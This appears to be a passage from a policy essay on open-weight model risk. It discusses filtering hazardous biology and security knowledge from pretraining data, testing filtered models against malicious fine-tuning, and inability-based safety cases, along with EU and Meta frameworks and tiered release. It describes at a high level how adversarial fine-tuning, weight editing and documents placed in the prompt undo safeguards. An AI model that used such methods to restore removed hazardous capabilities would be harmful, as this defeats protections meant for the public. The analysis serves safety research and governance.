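Narrower access could preserve some of the benefits. Tse and colleagues favour options such as access for vetted researchers. Thinking Machines says that letting people fine-tune a model on the company's servers captures most of the value of openness, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it offers such a service, called Tinker. Rosati's experiment required rearranging the weights directly, which a hosted service would probably not allow. Vetting also tends to exclude people without a well-known institution behind them.

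Filtering makes a checkpoint less useful, and the usual tests can fail to detect the loss. O'Brien's team tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics, the subjects a vaccine researcher would care most about, because those overlap too much with the hazardous material.

Computer security is probably harder still. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive skills. Defenders benefit from open models because they can run them on their own systems while investigating an attack, so a filter that made models bad at finding flaws would hurt defenders too.

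A company that hosts its model could reasonably reject filtering because a narrow filter might barely reduce the danger, a broad one would make the model worse at science, and the company has other safeguards that it can update. The developer of an open model has no such safeguards, so the same loss in scientific ability may be worth accepting.

The loss may also be manageable if only a few specialists need the missing knowledge. The developer could publish the filtered model, train a private copy on the removed text, and give registered biologists access to that copy. A hospital that needs to keep its data on its own machines couldn't use the private copy unless the developer gave it the weights.

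### Safety cases based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An inability-based case is an argument that the model couldn't perform a harmful task even if someone tried to make it. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers consider resistance to many kinds of tampering strong evidence of inability. If extensive fine-tuning can't bring out a skill, the model probably doesn't have it.

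Testing a model for hidden abilities by fine-tuning it works best when the weights are private. Users can't fine-tune the model themselves, so the developer's tests are harsher than anything it will face in normal use. When the weights are open, attackers can fine-tune the model too, both to uncover hidden abilities and to teach it new ones. A filtered model will learn almost anything given enough good data, so a claim that an open model can't do something has to specify how much fine-tuning it holds for.

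For a budget B, the developer wants to know

W(B) = max over every attack a costing at most B of H(a)

where H(a) is the model's hazardous capability after attack a. Testers can only try some of the possible attacks, so their highest result is always less than or equal to W(B). Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds", but O'Brien and colleagues are more careful, and say their tests give only a lower bound on the worst case.

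A convincing case for release would require testing the model against far more than fine-tuning with one set of settings. Tse and colleagues list other attacks, including editing, pruning, compressing and merging models. Testers should search for starting weights that let the model learn faster, as Rosati's group did, and combine fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. They should measure performance on practical tasks as well as multiple-choice questions, and compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. Their budget should be well above what likely attackers can afford today, because computation will get cheaper and nobody can take back released weights.

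*Deep Ignorance* doesn't meet this standard. None of its defences held when a model was fine-tuned and then given documents in the prompt, and the team calls filtering and circuit breaking "useful – but not unbreakable" for open models. Releasing its models is still easy to defend, because they contain less knowledge of hazardous biology than other open models of similar size. That argument rests on marginal risk and wouldn't help the developer of a leading model.

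The gpt-oss study is closer to a real inability case because it specifies a budget and a threshold, and the model remained below the threshold after a serious attack. Wallace and colleagues say the study alone doesn't determine the risk level, which also depends on how attacks might happen and what safeguards exist.

### What rules and frameworks ask

Most open projects have few duties under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with systemic risk. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and the chapter's drafters explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to be covered. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 3.1 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 1/320 of the threshold. Free, open-source models without systemic risk are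 exempt even from the code's documentation duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

For models with systemic risk, the commitments published on artificialintelligenceact.eu require signatories to define what risk they will accept, decide on that basis whether to proceed, and reduce risk throughout the model's life. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) includes filtering and cleaning training data among the measures that can count toward reducing risk. Signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art. If filtering became standard practice for large open models, a developer that skipped it might have to explain why.

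Meta says that its standards apply to open releases, controlled access and closed deployments. Under its framework, Meta assigns a model a risk level before applying safeguards, and deploys a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also updates its published risk report when a closed model becomes open. A framework like this can give developers an indirect reason to filter pretraining data, because a model that knows less about weapons should receive a lower risk level before safeguards are applied.

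Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists fine-tuning, misuse filtering, blocking some locations and staged release among the example safeguards in Meta's earlier framework. Blocking locations does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and further fine-tuning can undo safeguards added by fine-tuning.

Several proposals offer intermediate steps between open and closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for a tiered approach, and Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Green models can be released with open weights, provided the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or maliciously fine-tunes the model. Yellow models need restricted or staged release, and red models stay unpublished. Tse and colleagues' example of staged release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested before wider access and, eventually,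 publication of the full weights.

Tse and colleagues call pretraining filtering "one of the most durable defenses currently available" and say that filtered models strongly resist adversarial fine-tuning with no loss of unrelated abilities. They cite three studies, but only *Deep Ignorance* really supports the claim about fine-tuning. Chen's team at Anthropic left fine-tuning to later work, and Maini's team found that filtering alone made a model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Tse and colleagues also don't explain how much a filter should count when a developer uses their framework to assign a model to a zone.

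*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, repeats the finding that filtering made a model over ten times as resistant as post-training defences did. The post-training defences were very easy to undo, which makes that ratio less impressive. The agenda also says that assessing the worst case for an open model requires testing it after malicious fine-tuning. Thinking Machines did this for Inkling. It based its decision to publish on tests of the finished models, and describes pretraining data curation as an active research question, not an established solution.
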